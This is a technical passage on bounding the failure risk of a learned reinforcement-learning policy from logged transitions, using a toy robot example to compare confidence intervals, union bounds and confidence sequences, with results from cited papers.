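| Mixture in the log (200 dashes in 1,200 moves) | 0.258 | 1.31% |

A program that counts moves between states without recording the action can produce only the last row. That row overstates the risk of always driving forward and, more seriously, makes a policy that always dashes appear to meet the 2% limit when its estimated risk is 3.67%.

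The transition probabilities also depend on how the deployed program runs the policy. If the learning algorithm produces a randomised policy, the program may either draw actions at random or always take the most probable one. These are two different policies, and only the one in use should go into the formula. If two actions are tied and nobody knows which one the program will choose, it is safer to keep both in the model and calculate the highest risk that any choice between them could produce. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* calls a rule that allows several actions in a state a "permissive policy". The formula also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. If the policy has a memory, its contents have to be part of the state.

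### When the model only repeats the failure rate

In the robot's original log, 8 of the 798 episodes ended in a fall. That is 1.0025%, and the model's answer, 0.008/0.798, is the same number. This is not a coincidence. Multiplying each equation by the number of departures from its state gives

1,000 · x(Start) = 210 · x(Edge)

210 · x(Edge) = 202 · x(Start) + 8

Adding the two equations cancels 210 · x(Edge), leaving 798 · x(Start) = 8.

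The same thing happens in any log that consists entirely of complete episodes of one fixed policy. Let n(s) be the number of departures from state s and n(s,s') the number of moves from s to s'. Suppose for now that the policy is deterministic and that every fall ends the episode. The empirical model's risk satisfies, for every state s that does not end the episode,

n(s) · x(s) = sum over s' of n(s,s') · x(s')

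Now add these equations together. On the right, each x(s') appears once for every arrival in s'. Arrivals in unsafe endings contribute 1 each, for a total of F, the number of failed episodes. Arrivals in safe endings contribute nothing. For the remaining states,

sum over s of n(s) · x(s) = sum over s of arrivals(s) · x(s) + F

With no cut-offs, every departure from a state follows either an arrival or the start of an episode, so n(s) = arrivals(s) + N0(s). Substituting this and cancelling the arrivals leaves

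sum over s of N0(s) · x(s) = F

Dividing by the number of episodes gives the model's average risk over the recorded starting states on the left and the observed share of failures on the right. In this situation, building a model and solving its equations gives the same estimate as counting the falls. (For a randomised policy, the equality is exact if the model uses the observed frequency of each action. Using π(a|s) instead gives a slightly different answer.)

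The proof does not use the Markov property, so the model's overall risk matches the observed failure rate even if the states leave out something important, such as wet wheels. This match is no longer guaranteed when the data come from other policies.

Cut-offs are one reason to use the model anyway. Suppose the trainer stops every episode after two steps, and 1,000 episodes produce the same transition counts as before: 790 dockings, 210 visits to the Edge, 202 recoveries and 8 falls. The observed failure rate is 0.8%, but 202 episodes stopped with the robot back at Start and still at risk of falling. The flow equation becomes 1,000 · x(Start) = 8 + 202 · x(Start), which again gives an estimate of 1.00%.

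For other starting states, the model's estimate can differ from the direct estimate. Suppose 175 of the robot's 798 complete episodes reached the Edge at least once. All 8 falls happened in those episodes, so the direct estimate of the risk from the Edge is 8/175 = 4.6%. The model gives 4.8%, because it also uses the drives in the other 623 episodes to estimate what happens after a recovery. *The optimal unbiased value estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2010) shows that the two methods agree if there is no discounting and every episode that carries information about a state's value passes through that state. Otherwise they can differ, and in a chain with loops the model's estimate is typically biased. The bias shrinks exponentially as the number of episodes grows, and in some cases the biased estimate is more accurate than the best unbiased one.

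The counts have the biggest advantage over the failure rate when the policy has changed during training. The failure rate over a whole run is an average over many discarded policies, while the counts can be reused for the final one. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) studies how much data this takes when the logged actions came from a changing or greedy policy, and applies the results to evaluating a fixed policy. The policy being evaluated doesn't need to have been run before. The 3.67% estimate for always dashing came from 200 single dashes and the recovery attempts of a robot that drove forward.

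The same counts can be used to answer new questions. Chen and colleagues note that a learned model can often be reused for new tasks without collecting more data, and Mao and colleagues give the same reason for learning a model instead of testing one property by simulation. For example, the robot's counts give an estimated fall risk of 0.21 × 0.0381 = 0.8% for a deadline of two steps, without another run.

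## How far one estimated probability can be wrong

The robot fell on 8 of its 210 recovery attempts, or 3.8%, although the true probability is 5%. An estimate like this needs a margin of error, which a confidence interval provides. The interval is a range computed from the counts by a method that produces a range containing the true value with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. If a thousand people repeated the experiment and each computed a 95% interval, we would expect at least 950 of the intervals to contain the true probability.

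Suppose for now that someone fixed the number of visits in advance, at 1,000 uses of "forward" and 210 of "recover". Each attempt is then an independent trial with the same probability, like a toss of a biased coin. A training log breaks this assumption because the agent's earlier results influence what it tries next. The next section covers confidence sequences, which account for this.

### Hoeffding's inequality

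The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent trials, the chance that the observed frequency P̂ misses the true probability P by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²)

If we are willing to be wrong with probability δ, we set this expression equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The interval is P̂ ± ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Halving its width takes four times as many visits.

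### Sharing out the permitted error

A model has many transition probabilities, and the safety calculation requires all their intervals to be correct at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If there are m state-action pairs, allowing each an error probability of δ/m keeps the probability that any interval in the model is wrong to at most δ.

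The robot has two pairs, so for 95% overall confidence each gets 2.5%. Hoeffding's formula then gives

- forward: √( ln(80) / 2,000 ) = 0.047
- recover: √( ln(80) / 420 ) = 0.102

Each pair needs only one interval here because it has two possible next states. If the estimated chance of falling is too low by 0.01, the estimated chance of recovering is too high by 0.01, so a bound on one error also bounds the other. With three or more next states, each needs its own interval and its own share of the pair's error probability.

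*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to split the error probability evenly over all the uncertain transitions. An environment with 10,000 states, five actions and four next states per action has 200,000 transitions, so each interval may fail with a probability of only 0.00000025. Making the error probability per interval 100,000 times smaller to reach this level less than doubles Hoeffding's half-width for 1,000 visits, from 0.047 to 0.089.

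If the counts come from fresh runs of a finished policy, the intervals need to cover only the state-action pairs that the policy uses. If the agent chose its policy using the same counts, it may have picked actions because they happened to go well, so the intervals have to cover every pair it could have picked.

### Tighter intervals

Hoeffding's formula uses the number of visits but not the observed frequency, so its bound has to cover the worst case, a probability near one half. The observed frequency of an outcome that happens 4% of the time varies much less than it would in that case. Two common methods use this to give a tighter bound.

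The empirical Bernstein interval uses the observed variance, P̂(1 − P̂). In the form that Chen and colleagues quote, its half-width is

√( 2 · P̂(1 − P̂) · ln(4/δ) / (n − 1) ) + 7 · ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The first term is small if the outcome is rare or nearly certain. The second term is needed because the variance is estimated, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. For the robot, the Bernstein half-width is 0.053 for "forward", which is wider than Hoeffding's, and 0.099 for "recover", which is only slightly narrower. With 100 times as many recovery attempts and the same frequency, the Bernstein half-width would be 0.005 and Hoeffding's 0.010. Chen and colleagues state the bound for the average of any quantity over the next states, such as the future risk, provided the quantity was not computed from the same counts.

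The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly with the probabilities of the possible counts. Its upper end is the value of P at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only δ/2. If the robot's true chance of falling were 7.9%, it would fall 8 times or fewer in 210 attempts with a probability of 1.25%, which is half of the 2.5% for this pair, so the upper end is 7.9%. The lower end is the value at which 8 or more falls would be equally unlikely. For k occurrences in n visits, the ends are

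- lower: the δ/2 quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, or 0 if k = 0
- upper: the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, or 1 if k = n

Most statistics libraries can compute these quantiles. For the robot, the three methods give:

| Method | Start to Edge | Edge to Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.163 to 0.257 | 0 to 0.140 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.157 to 0.263 | 0 to 0.137 |
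| Clopper-Pearson | 0.182 to 0.240 | 0.015 to 0.079 |
| True value | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Clopper-Pearson is the best choice here, especially for falls, where its upper bound is little more than half of Hoeffding's. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues also recommend it in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). They calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 trials with Hoeffding's formula and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson.

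For the robot, only the upper ends matter to the safety limit, because more drifting and more falling both increase the risk. If the analyst decides this before looking at the data, the whole 2.5% can go to the upper end, which lowers the two upper ends to 0.237 and 0.074.

### Intervals to avoid

The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, is P̂ ± z·√(P̂(1 − P̂)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It fails badly for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 1% and the robot makes 50 attempts. There is about a 61% chance that it never falls, in which case the interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval therefore misses the true value about 61% of the time, although it is supposed to miss at most 5% of the time.

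Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if it reaches the stated confidence for every possible true probability, not just on average. Several popular intervals, including the Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, are not sound. The survey also covers the default settings of statistical model checkers, programs that estimate probabilities by simulation. Of the eight tools that can work with a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, and three of those used Hoeffding's formula.

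The Clopper-Pearson interval is a better option than the Wilson interval with a "continuity correction", a small adjustment that makes the interval wider. At high confidence levels, the corrected Wilson interval can contain the true probability less often than stated when that probability is close to 0 or 1, and most safety checks meet both conditions. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) state in *What Are the Odds?* that it reaches the stated confidence for every true probability, but Budde and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, list it as unsound.

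### The total error over all next states

Sometimes the sum of the errors over all next states is more useful than each error separately. For an action with K possible next states, the Weissman bound guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

sum over s' of |P̂(s,a,s') − P(s,a,s')| ≤ √( 2 · [ ln(2^K − 2) + ln(1/δ) ] / n )

With K = 2, the right-hand side is exactly twice Hoeffding's half-width, as expected, because the two errors have the same size. The robot's limits are 0.094 for "forward" and 0.204 for "recover".

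The methods differ when there are more next states. For an action with 10 next states, 1,000 visits and δ = 2.5%, the Weissman bound limits the total error to 0.146, while ten Hoeffding intervals of ±0.058 allow a total of up to 0.58. But the Hoeffding interval is tighter for one particular next state, such as Fall. The errors must add up to zero, so the Weissman bound limits a single error to half the total, or 0.073, compared with 0.058 for Hoeffding. With 100 next states, these limits grow to 0.19 and 0.067. Meggendorfer and colleagues use separate intervals partly because the Weissman bound scales poorly with the number of next states.

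### Harms too rare to appear in the log

If an action never led to a fall in n attempts, the estimate is zero, but the upper limit is not. The largest fall probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − P)^n = 0.05, which gives

P ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This "rule of three" approximates the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a count of zero. For 20 attempts without a fall, the exact limit is 14%. Ruling out a one-in-a-million hazard would take about three million recovery attempts without a fall. At the rate of recovery attempts per episode in the robot's log, that would take more than 11 million episodes.

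The choice of interval matters a lot for rare harms. The next table shows how many visits without a failure each method needs to rule out a hazard, using one-sided intervals at 95% confidence.

| Hazard to rule out | Clopper-Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 860 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,600 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 trillion |

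Hoeffding's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the other two shrink in proportion to 1/n when there are no failures.

The three million visits are for one state-action pair. If 50,000 pairs share the 5% error probability, each needs 13.8 million visits without a failure, or about 690 billion transitions in total. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so three million visits would only rule out failure probabilities above 1.6 in a million.

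### Next states that nobody has seen

The intervals above assume a known list of possible next states. A state missing from that list has no interval. Ruling out a missing state requires the black-box assumption from the first section, that every possible next state has probability at least p_min.

If p_min is 0.01, the chance of missing a particular next state in n visits is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 0.1% at n = 688. We can use the union bound again to limit the chance of missing any next state at all. At most 100 next states can have a probability of 0.01 or more, so this chance is at most 100 × 0.99^n, which falls below 0.1% at n = 1,146.

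The robot made only 210 recovery attempts. If "recover" had a third outcome with a probability of 1%, perhaps getting a wheel stuck, that outcome would have a 12% chance of never appearing in the log.

Meggendorfer and colleagues describe another test, which uses the intervals. If the lower ends for all the next states seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another. This test is much less sensitive than counting visits. After 1,000 drives, the lower ends for Dock and Edge add up to 0.942, which leaves room for a 1% outcome, even though the chance of 1,000 drives all missing such an outcome is less than 1 in 20,000.

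The value of p_min has to come from outside the log, for example from the simulator's code, and it greatly affects how much data is needed. Lally and colleagues know the possible transitions in their test environments and give each a minimum probability of 0.01. For a model of sepsis treatment they use 0.0001, because the model's smallest transition probability is about that size. Finding a next state that rare with 99.9% confidence would take about 69,000 visits to the pair.

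### Getting more from the same data

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much the choice of statistics matters. Their baseline was the standard method, which splits the error probability evenly over all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. They tested several improvements on eight models from the PRISM benchmark suite, a standard collection for probabilistic model checkers that includes protocols for wireless networks and assigning network addresses. They added a Mars rover model to test one improvement that had no visible effect on the other models.

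One experiment compares the calculated number of samples that the improved method and the baseline need to estimate every transition probability to a given precision. A factor of 2 in the table means that the improved method needs half as many.

| Improvement | Average factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One interval for pairs with two next states | 1.05 | 1.09 |
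| Treating the pairs as independent | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging regions the agent can stay in forever | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Merging chains of states | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of these, with the corrected Wilson interval | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Using the question being asked as well | 91 | 1,579 |

The combined result uses the Wilson interval, which Budde and colleagues reject, but this hardly affects the conclusion because Wilson and Clopper-Pearson performed almost identically in the test. The gain from Clopper-Pearson is modest in the worst case, when the probability is near one half. It is much larger for rare failures, as the robot's intervals show.

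Independence helps little because the union bound is already close to the best possible. For two independent pairs, each interval could have a 2.53% chance of failing instead of 2.5%.

The robot example shows how merging chains works. The robot can enter the Edge only by driving forward from Start, so each pass has three possible results. Of the 1,000 passes, 790 ended at the Dock, 202 back at Start and 8 in a fall. We can estimate the chance of a fall per pass directly from the 8 in 1,000. At 95% overall confidence, this gives an upper limit of 1.76%, while multiplying the separate upper limits for drifting and falling gives 0.240 × 0.079 = 1.91%. The merged limit is tighter, but the merged estimate can't be reused for a policy that takes a different action at the Edge.

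Merging the regions that an agent can stay in forever depends on every state in a region having the same chance of reaching the target. This is true if the agent chooses the actions that maximize that chance. A fixed policy may not choose those actions, so merging these regions is not valid for checking a learned policy.

Leaving out transitions that cannot affect the answer produced by far the largest savings. If no path leads from a storeroom to an unsafe state, the robot's movements inside the storeroom don't affect its risk of falling, so those transitions need no intervals and no share of the error probability. To leave them out, the analyst has to know which transitions are possible, which in an unfamiliar environment must first be established from the data and a value for p_min.

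In a more realistic experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues used simulated data to answer nine specific questions, such as the probability of missing a deadline. They ran the baseline on a full data set, then looked for the smallest part of it on which the improved method was at least as precise. The improved method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and more than 10 times fewer for six of the nine questions. The largest reduction, from 61,140 samples to 455, was for a deadline question about assigning network addresses.

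Some of these comparisons use a very poor baseline. For one wireless network, the baseline used almost 2.5 million samples and still only narrowed a probability to a range 0.91 wide. Matching that width with 179,000 samples is a large reduction, but neither result would be useful in a safety check.

### Pooling transitions that share a parameter

Pooling the counts of transitions known to have the same probability also narrows the intervals. Suppose the platform has a second edge with the same surface, and the robot fell there on 12 of 290 attempts. Pooling gives 20 falls in 500 attempts, which lowers the Clopper-Pearson upper limit from 7.9% to 6.4% at the same confidence level as before.

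Pooling also leaves fewer intervals for the error probability to cover, because each distinct unknown probability needs only one. It is especially helpful for rare harms, since excluding a one-in-a-million hazard on a thousand identical edges takes three million attempts in total rather than three million per edge.

The method of Schnitzer and colleagues also covers probabilities that are related but not equal, by turning each interval into a limit on the parameters they share. Suppose an outcome has the unknown probability θ in one place and 1 − θ in another, and both intervals run from 0.4 to 0.7. The interval for 1 − θ means that θ is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the two intervals together put θ between 0.4 and 0.6. With many transitions and several parameters, the method uses linear programming, a standard way to find the largest and smallest values that satisfy a set of linear limits. This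 does not increase the probability of error, because whenever all the original intervals are right, the true parameters satisfy every limit.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested this on six types of environment at 99.9% confidence, with 100,000 simulated runs each. One Mars rover model has 191,868 states and about a million transitions, but only six unknown parameters. Pooling equal probabilities alone left the best policy's success probability between 0 and 0.797. Also using the known relationships narrowed this range to 0.488–0.515 and increased the computing time from 92 to 115 seconds. In an aircraft model, the range shrank from 0.67–0.81 to 0.72–0.77.

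The gains were sometimes smaller. In another environment, the range shrank by less than half, and in the largest betting game this version of the method did not finish within two hours. When the agent also used the intervals to decide where to collect data, it sometimes reached the same guaranteed performance with about a tenth of the runs.

Collecting more data does not correct a wrong assumption about how probabilities are related. If two edges are assumed to have the same fall probability, but the true values are 5% and 1%, and the robot visits both equally often, the pooled estimate converges to 3%. With enough data, the interval around that estimate excludes both true values, and anyone relying on the estimate would underestimate the danger at the more slippery edge.

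The method partly checks the assumed relationships. If no parameter values satisfy all the limits at once, the relationships are probably wrong, because this happens with probability at most δ when they are correct. The analyst can then go back to the separate intervals. But wrong relationships can fit the data by chance, especially when there is little data, so passing the check does not confirm them. It is worth comparing the two edges' separate fall rates before pooling them.

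## Error bounds when the data decide what is sampled and when to stop

The intervals in the last section assume that the number of visits is fixed in advance, but in a training log it is not. An analyst may also look at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. Either problem can make an interval wrong more often than its stated confidence allows.

### Independent outcomes, dependent counts

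By the Markov property, every recovery attempt has the same 5% chance of a fall, whatever happened before. We can imagine that someone drew the outcomes of all possible recovery attempts before training began and wrote them in a column. Each attempt reveals the next entry. The agent influences when this happens, but it can't skip or change an entry. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) use this picture in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* and note that it is statistically indistinguishable from drawing each outcome when it is needed. Successive outcomes of one state-action pair are therefore still independent draws from the same distribution.

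However, the number of draws now depends on their outcomes. A learning agent may avoid the Edge after a few falls. Even with a fixed policy and a fixed number of episodes, the number of recovery attempts depends on their outcomes, because a robot that recovers can drift to the Edge again in the same episode, while a fall ends the episode.

For example, an agent might try an action that causes harm with probability 0.1. If the first attempt causes no harm, the agent tries once more. Otherwise, it stops.

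| Outcomes | Probability | Estimated harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.10 | 1 |
| Safe, then harm | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Safe, then safe | 0.81 | 0 |

The expected estimate is 0.10 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.145, although every attempt had a harm probability of 0.1. A second attempt follows only a harmless first one, so it can raise an estimate of 0 but never lower an estimate of 1.

The expected totals are still in the right proportion. On average there are 0.19 harms in 1.9 attempts, which is 0.1. Shin and colleagues prove that this always holds if the expected number of attempts is finite, and derive a formula for the bias of the estimate:

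bias = −Cov(estimate, number of visits) / (expected number of visits)

Here the covariance is −0.0855, so the bias is 0.0855/1.9 = 0.045. The bias matters when combining logs from parallel workers. If a thousand workers each followed the rule above, the average of their estimates would be close to 0.145, but adding up their counts before dividing would give a value close to 0.1.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version for "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options with no changing state. If the agent tends to return to options that have done well, each option's average result is biased below its true mean. An option with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the true mean, but an option with an unlucky start may get too few trials to correct its average.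 If a good result means no harm, the harm rate in the log is therefore biased above the true probability of harm.

This error makes a safety check more cautious, but the check cannot rely on it. The theorem covers a fixed option at a fixed time, not a Q-learner moving between states, and a learner whose reward ignores falls is not trained to avoid them.

### Stopping or choosing because the results look good

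Suppose a specification allows "recover" to fail at most 4% of the time. The true failure rate is 5%, so the robot should not pass. A tester makes 100 attempts and passes the robot if the observed failure rate is 4% or lower. The robot passes in 44% of such tests.

Now suppose the tester keeps going whenever the observed rate is above 4%, checking again after every attempt. The chance of eventually passing the robot rises to 64%. Even a tester who has seen 5 falls in 100 attempts, which matches the true rate, has a 62% chance of later seeing a rate of 4%.

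A stopping rule can also bias the estimate substantially. Shin and colleagues work out the case of stopping at the first success. If success means a trial without harm and the true probability of harm is 10%, the estimate would average 5.2%.

Choosing between actions has a similar effect. Suppose two actions each cause harm 10% of the time, the agent tries each ten times, and the final policy uses the one with fewer harms. The estimated harm rate for the chosen action then averages 5.0%, half the true value. Shin and colleagues show that the bias from choosing or stopping on good results is opposite to the bias from returning to successful options, so the net error in a real log can be positive or negative.

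### Why repeated intervals fail

Repeated checking is still unsafe when a confidence interval replaces the estimate. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. With large samples and equally spaced checks, the chance that the textbook interval misses at least once is about 8% for two checks, 14% for five and 25% for twenty.

With unlimited checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability is 100%. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability as the sample grows. Measured in standard errors, the largest deviations grow like √(2 · ln ln n), which is about 1.97 at a thousand samples, 2.29 at a million and 2.58 at a trillion. This growth is extremely slow but has no upper limit. The usual intervals have a half-width of roughly a fixed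 number of standard errors, so one of them eventually misses the true probability. In their June 2026 paper, Kueffner and colleagues prove that for any interval of this type, including Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper-Pearson, there is a true probability for which the chance that all the intervals are right is zero.

They apply this result to a common procedure for estimating probabilities in an unknown MDP:

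1. Sample some runs and count the transitions.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each transition probability.
3. Compute the resulting range for the probability of reaching the target.
4. If the range is still too wide, go back to step 1.

Most published versions reuse the full error probability each time they reach step 2. The proofs justify this on the grounds that only the last set of intervals matters and that those intervals are correct with the stated confidence. But the decision to stop depends on those intervals, and an interval that satisfies the stopping rule may be more likely to be wrong than one computed at a fixed sample size.

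Kueffner and colleagues construct a counterexample with four states. The first state has one action, which leads to the second state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. From the second state, another action always leads to the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal is p. Suppose the procedure keeps sampling the first action endlessly but samples the second so rarely that the second action's interval still runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two intervals gives a range from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the first action's interval. The procedure stops when this range is narrower than the required precision ε.

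If ε equals p, the procedure stops exactly when U drops below p, which is when the range no longer contains p. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens with probability 1, so a range meant to contain p 90% of the time, for example, always misses it when the procedure stops.

The paper names six works whose correctness proofs have this flaw:

- Weininger, Grover and colleagues (2021), on games that track the flow of information
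- Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), on long-run average rewards
- Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), on robust "anytime" learning of MDPs
- Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), on finding strategies with limited sampling
- Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), on controlling systems with non-Gaussian noise
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), on learning to satisfy goals stated in temporal logic

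Weininger and Wienhöft, who are among the new paper's four authors, each co-wrote one of the six. The exception among the earlier methods is the 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues, which divides the error probability between the checks.

The counterexample invalidates the proofs but does not show that the published results are wrong. It requires a precision exactly equal to the unknown answer and very lopsided sampling. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing programs fail reliably, which they attribute to the programs' very cautious Hoeffding bound. At a true probability of one half, a 95% Hoeffding interval extends 2.72 standard errors either way, and √(2 · ln ln n) does not reach that value until n is about 10¹⁷, though a chance deviation can be that large much earlier. For a single transition, the rule "stop when the interval is narrow enough" also does not depend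 on the outcomes, because the width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of visits.

A tighter interval removes some of this accidental protection. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1, so a tester who waits for a narrow interval tends to stop after unusually few falls. Budde and colleagues calculated that, at a stated confidence of 90%, this procedure is right less than 90% of the time for some true probabilities. In their survey of ten statistical model checkers, only two had a sound default method for users who ask for a given precision. Among the other eight, UPPAAL SMC repeatedly computed the Clopper-Pearson interval, and PRISM did the same with an interval based on Student's t distribution.

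### Dividing the error between planned checks

The simplest remedy is a schedule fixed before anyone looks at the data. For one state-action pair with a permitted error probability of δ, it works as follows:

1. Choose the visit counts at which to check, for example 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on.
2. Give each check a share of δ so that the shares add up to at most 1. Check number i could get 6/(π²i²), which is 61% for the first check, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.
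3. When the pair reaches one of these visit counts, compute an ordinary interval from the outcomes so far, using that check's share of δ as its error probability.
4. Between checks, keep using the values that all the intervals so far have in common.

By the union bound, all the intervals are correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the schedule continues. The schedule has to count visits to the pair rather than episodes, because the number of visits in a fixed number of episodes still depends on the outcomes. The program also has to save the pair's counts at each check.

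Giving each check half the share of the one before is also valid, but the shares then shrink so fast that the checks must be increasingly far apart for the half-width to shrink to zero. With a check every 100 visits and Hoeffding's formula, the half-width shrinks to zero under the 1/i² shares, but under the halving shares it never drops below 5.9 percentage points, no matter how much data arrives.

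Chen and colleagues describe a related technique for proofs about reinforcement learning. They derive an error bound as if the visit counts were fixed, then apply the union bound over all the counts that could have occurred. For a single pair known to have at most 1,000 visits, each possible count gets an error probability of δ/1,000. If an algorithm updates its estimates only when a count doubles, the proof has to cover far fewer combinations of counts.

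### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence needs no schedule because it gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary 95% intervals, which have at least a 95% chance of being right at each sample size considered separately, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of being right at all sample sizes at once. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this guarantee is equivalent to being right with the same probability at any stopping time, including one chosen in response to the data.

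One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible value of the unknown probability. Take the claim that the robot's fall probability is q. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each attempt, predicts a fall probability u from the earlier outcomes. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

- u/q if the robot falls
- (1 − u)/(1 − q) if it recovers

If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1, so the bets are fair. This requires the gambler to make each prediction before seeing the outcome. The product of the multipliers is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the gambler's predictions and the claim fit the data.

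By Ville's inequality, a gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting money. To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 1/δ. The expected money is still at most 1, and a gambler who succeeds has at least 1/δ, so the probability of success is at most δ. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this inequality as the basis of most, if not all, methods for constructing confidence sequences.

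The confidence sequence consists of every q against which the gambler has not reached 1/δ. If q is the true value, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the true value stays in the sequence with probability at least 1 − δ.

A convenient prediction is u = (falls so far + 1)/(attempts so far + 2), the estimate with a pseudo-count of 1. After k falls in n attempts, the gambler's money is then

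1 / [ (n + 1) · (probability of exactly k falls in n attempts if the fall probability is q) ]

For the robot's 8 falls in 210 attempts and an error probability of 2.5%, the threshold is 40 units. Betting against the claim q = 12% gives the gambler about 220 units, so the sequence excludes 12%. Betting against q = 8% leaves only 0.7 units, so 8% stays in the interval, which runs from 0.7% to 10.9%.

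The next table compares this method with the others at the same error probability. For the schedule, it uses only the interval from the check after 200 attempts, assuming that all 8 falls came in those attempts.

| Method | Range for the fall probability |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 210 visits fixed in advance | 1.5% to 7.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson on the schedule 100, 200, 400, … | 1.1% to 9.8% |
| Confidence sequence from likelihood ratios | 0.7% to 10.9% |
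| Clopper-Pearson, equal shares for every count up to 1,000 | 0.5% to 12.5% |

The sequence raises the upper end by 3 percentage points, but its guarantee holds regardless of why the robot reached 210 attempts. *Universal Inference* (2019), which also uses likelihood ratios, proves that the guarantee holds even when someone chooses the sample size after seeing all the data, so the method is suitable for an existing log.

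For a model with many state-action pairs, Kueffner and colleagues divide the total error probability among the pairs and run a separate confidence sequence for each. A pair's interval improves whenever the agent visits that pair, and no global schedule is needed. They also bet against entire next-state distributions at once, which avoids dividing the error probability again among the next states. A one-dimensional search over the distributions these bets have not ruled out then finds the smallest and largest average of any quantity over the next states, such as the future risk. They call this method ValueTest.

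Reinforcement learning theory has long used bounds that hold throughout learning. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) bounds the total error over next states for all episodes and state-action pairs simultaneously. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) uses the counts N(s,a,s') to build intervals that hold in all T episodes, with a term ln(SAT/δ) for S states and A actions. These bounds are meant for proving how fast an algorithm learns, and they can be very loose on small samples. For the robot's fall probability, the formula from Li and colleagues gives a margin of nearly ±40 percentage points.

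All the robot's intervals assume that the fall probability stays the same. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) drops this assumption, but its intervals cover the average probability over the attempts so far. If the robot's wheels have worn down, the current probability may be higher than that average.

### Savings in samples

Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods on benchmark models that include network protocols and a version of Pac-Man. The 15 models they list have between 62 and 345,120 states. Each method could choose which actions to sample, and had to find the highest achievable probability of reaching a target to a given precision, with 90% or 99% confidence. The main baseline was a new implementation of the 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues, because the original code divided the error probability incorrectly. It also included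 later statistical improvements to make the comparison fair.

For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed. The scores below are geometric averages of these ratios, based on ten runs per model.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Likelihood-ratio sequences for single transitions | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson on a schedule for each pair | 1.6 |
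| Best version of the old four-step procedure | 5.9 |
| Old procedure with Hoeffding and halved shares | 22 |
| The 2019 algorithm | 50 |

The headline result, an average 50-fold reduction in samples, compares the 2019 algorithm with whichever method was best on each model. ValueTest alone needed about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 algorithm, and 4 to 5 times fewer than the best version of the old procedure. ValueTest timed out on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1.

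Clopper-Pearson on a schedule needed only about a quarter more samples than ValueTest. The same interval in the old procedure needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method, so much of the saving comes from treating each pair separately and updating the answer as samples arrive. Someone who already has a Clopper-Pearson function can easily get most of the benefit by using it on a schedule.

The required precision was 0.05 for seven of the 15 models and coarser for the others, up to 0.9 for one wireless network. A check against a 2% limit needs much finer precision, at which the methods could rank differently. The tests also let each method direct the sampling, which is impossible with a finished training log.

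### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether new data are available and whether anyone can commit in advance to when the test will end.

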